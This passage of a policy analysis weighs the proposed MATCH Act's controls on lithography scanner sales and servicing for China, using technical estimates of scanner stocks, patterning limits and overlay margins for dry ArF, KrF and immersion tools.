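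AEI goes further and says that current controls depend on the node or end use a buyer declares, instead of what a machine can do. This is wrong for the newer scanners. The Dutch limit of 2023 and the American one that followed use wavelength, resolution and overlay, and an NXT:2000i needs a licence whatever the buyer declares. AEI recommends setting limits by aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion, which is largely how the rules already work. AEI mentions elsewhere in its report that the rules use performance thresholds.

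The criticism was fair for scanners like the NXT:1980i. Until the Dutch rule of September 2024, a Chinese fab could buy one freely if it declared a purpose other than advanced logic, and AEI says most of the 2024 purchases were of this series. The Dutch rule requires a licence whatever purpose the buyer states, although that purpose can still influence whether officials grant it. For scanners with an overlay above 2.4 nm, the American controls still depend on the fab.

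AEI's example of the problem is also poor. It describes SMIC testing a scanner designed for 28 nm chips and using it for 7 nm, but the news report it links to is about a Chinese machine, evidently Yuliangsheng's. No export control on finished scanners could have stopped that sale.

AEI says its proposal would stop exports only of immersion scanners suited to advanced chips. The MATCH Act makes no exception for the others, so AEI's technical argument supports a lower threshold better than it supports the bill's total ban.

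The main weakness of a sales ban is that China already has at least 340 immersion scanners. SMIC's estimated capacity of 80,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2027 would need only 49 to 71 of them, running at 65% of their rated speed. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". That may be true of a country starting from nothing, but China has several times as many scanners as its advanced production needs.

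If scanners became scarce, Chinese fabs could move some from ordinary chips to advanced ones, as SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2023. SMIC had more than 100 DUV tools at the time, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it could use them to make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. That fits the figures above, by which 100,000 wafers a month would take 62 to 88 immersion scanners. Not every scanner would be suitable, since older ones have worse overlay, and the fabs would need other equipment too. But the Chinese government would probably protect AI chips first, so a ban could reduce the supply of 28 nm chips well before the supply of Ascends.

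The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have also prepared, stockpiling enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A sales ban would therefore have its main effect around 2030, when stocks run down and old scanners wear out. By then, Chinese immersion scanners may be in use at 28 nm.

### Dry ArF and KrF as well

SemiAnalysis argued in January 2023 that stopping 7 nm production would require controls on dry ArF scanners, and that stopping 14 nm would require controls on some KrF scanners too. Its argument rests on quadruple patterning, where the half-pitch to print is twice the final pitch:

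**k1 = 2 × final pitch × NA / wavelength**

For a dry ArF scanner and the 40 nm wires of TSMC's 7 nm node, this gives 2 × 40 × 0.93 / 193, or 0.385. For KrF and the 64 nm wires of the 16 nm node, it gives 2 × 64 × 0.93 / 248, or 0.48. An older KrF lens with an aperture of 0.80 gives 0.41. All three values are well above the minimum of 0.25, and fabs have worked at lower values for years.

The same formula is unsuitable for setting policy because it only gives the limit at which parallel lines become physically impossible to print, and fabs stop being able to make working chips long before that limit. By the formula, a KrF scanner could make the 40 nm wires of the 7 nm node, at a k1 of 0.30, and a dry ArF scanner could make the 28 nm wires of the 5 nm node, at 0.27. Only i-line would be ruled out, because it would need a k1 of 0.23 for the 64 nm wires.

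Quadruple patterning does not help print the cuts in those lines or the vias, the vertical contacts between layers of wiring. Two cuts on the same mask must be at least as far apart as the tightest pitch the scanner can print, about 220 nm for KrF, 130 nm for dry ArF and 76 nm for immersion. On 64 nm wires, a KrF scanner can put only every fourth line's cuts on one mask, so a dense layer needs four cut masks. The table gives these minimums and compares each scanner's overlay with the distance a cut can shift, a quarter of the pitch.

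| | KrF, 64 nm pitch | Dry ArF, 64 nm pitch | Dry ArF, 40 nm pitch | Immersion, 40 nm pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut masks | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Exposures including the lines | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Margin for a cut (nm) | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Overlay between machines (nm) | 15 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Share of the margin used | 94% | 25% | 40% | 25% |

The overlay figures are for Nikon's current KrF and dry ArF scanners and ASML's NXT:1980Di. KrF fails here because its alignment error alone leaves almost no margin for errors in the size of the cuts. Dry ArF does better than its age suggests on Nikon's machine, but not on the less accurate Chinese one.

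The openings are also smaller than the 110 nm that a KrF scanner can resolve. Cuts one pitch wide need openings of 64 nm. A fab can print a larger hole and narrow it by coating its walls, here with about 23 nm of film on each side. Vias are harder still, since they should be about as wide as the wires, 32 nm at this pitch. Every hole in a layer has to shrink by the same amount, and a small variation in the film can close some of them.

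SemiAnalysis mentions overlay but leaves out the limits for each node. Its estimate that a 14 nm wafer would cost 19% more also leaves out yield. If 12 layers each needed two more exposures than with immersion, and each added pass ruined 1% of the chips, the fab would lose another 21% of its output. It would also have to pay for the extra etching and deposition.

No company is known to have made 16/14 nm or 7 nm chips in volume without immersion or EUV scanners. The finest well-known process run on dry scanners is Intel's 45 nm, with wires at a pitch of about 160 nm. Dry ArF could probably serve as a slow and expensive fallback at 16/14 nm, but the claim that it could also work at 7 nm still rests only on calculation.

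Controls on dry ArF would cost ASML fairly little. Dry ArF machines made up 2% of its worldwide system sales in 2025 (about €0.5 billion), and KrF machines made up 4% (about €1 billion). Fabs making sensors, power chips and other simple products would bear more of the burden, and Nikon and Canon would also lose sales. KrF would also be a poor place to draw the line, because SMEE already sells a KrF machine with the same stated resolution and overlay as foreign models.

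The MATCH Act could extend controls to dry ArF and KrF scanners without another law. It covers immersion scanners at a minimum, and it would also require officials to review all chipmaking equipment every year and add any type that China does not make in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. In the U.S. Senate bill, "sufficient" means 75% of the demand from China and the other restricted countries, and "comparable" means that chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use the Chinese tool. Dry ArF would almost certainly meet both conditions for control, and KrF probably would too, since Chinese tools of all types made up only 18% of Chinese fabs' lithography purchases in 2025. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Canon among the bill's main targets, although Canon makes no immersion scanners.

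### Servicing and spare parts

Unlike a sales ban, a control on servicing affects the scanners China already owns. The laser's electrodes erode, seals and nozzles around the immersion water wear out, and stages and sensors drift out of adjustment. ASML's engineers replace worn parts and recalibrate the machine with the company's own software. The MATCH Act's broad definition of servicing covers all of this work, as well as remote diagnosis, training and advice on adjusting a process.

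Estimates of how long scanners would last without this help vary:

- AEI says they need specialised maintenance about every six months.
- IO+ reports that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.
- FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that ending servicing and tightening sales could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

All three forecasts can be right, because they describe different stages of decline, but none comes with data from scanners that have lost their maker's support. They also seem to assume that Chinese fabs would find no substitutes. China has 340 scanners, and SMIC's advanced chips would need at most 71 of them in 2027, so fabs could take parts from nearly four scanners for each one they kept running. This would not work for parts that had worn out everywhere, and parts from one model may not fit another. Still, doing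 so would delay the effect on AI chips and bring it forward for ordinary ones.

Ending service could also help China copy the machines. Graphein told The Economist that unserviced scanners would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Chinese engineers can already dismantle a scanner, but its owner then loses a productive machine and risks losing ASML's support. A complete ban would remove that deterrent and put experienced engineers on the job market. Lenses and stages would still be difficult to copy, because taking one apart does not show how to make it. Chinese toolmakers could much more easily learn how to maintain and adjust the scanners, which is the knowledge they lack most.

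ASML could also face punishment in China if it stopped servicing tools there on American orders. Under Chinese decrees from 2026, a foreign firm risks severe penalties if it breaks a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions, according to IO+. Beijing could also further restrict exports of critical raw materials.

Replacing a servicing ban with a licence requirement reduces these risks. Officials could allow ASML to maintain scanners at 28 nm plants, refuse permission at SMIC's advanced fabs and tighten the rules later. ASML's engineers would remain in the country, where they can see how customers use the machines. The rules would be harder to enforce for spare parts than for engineers' visits, because a company with both kinds of fab could order a part for a 28 nm line and fit it to a scanner making 7 nm chips.
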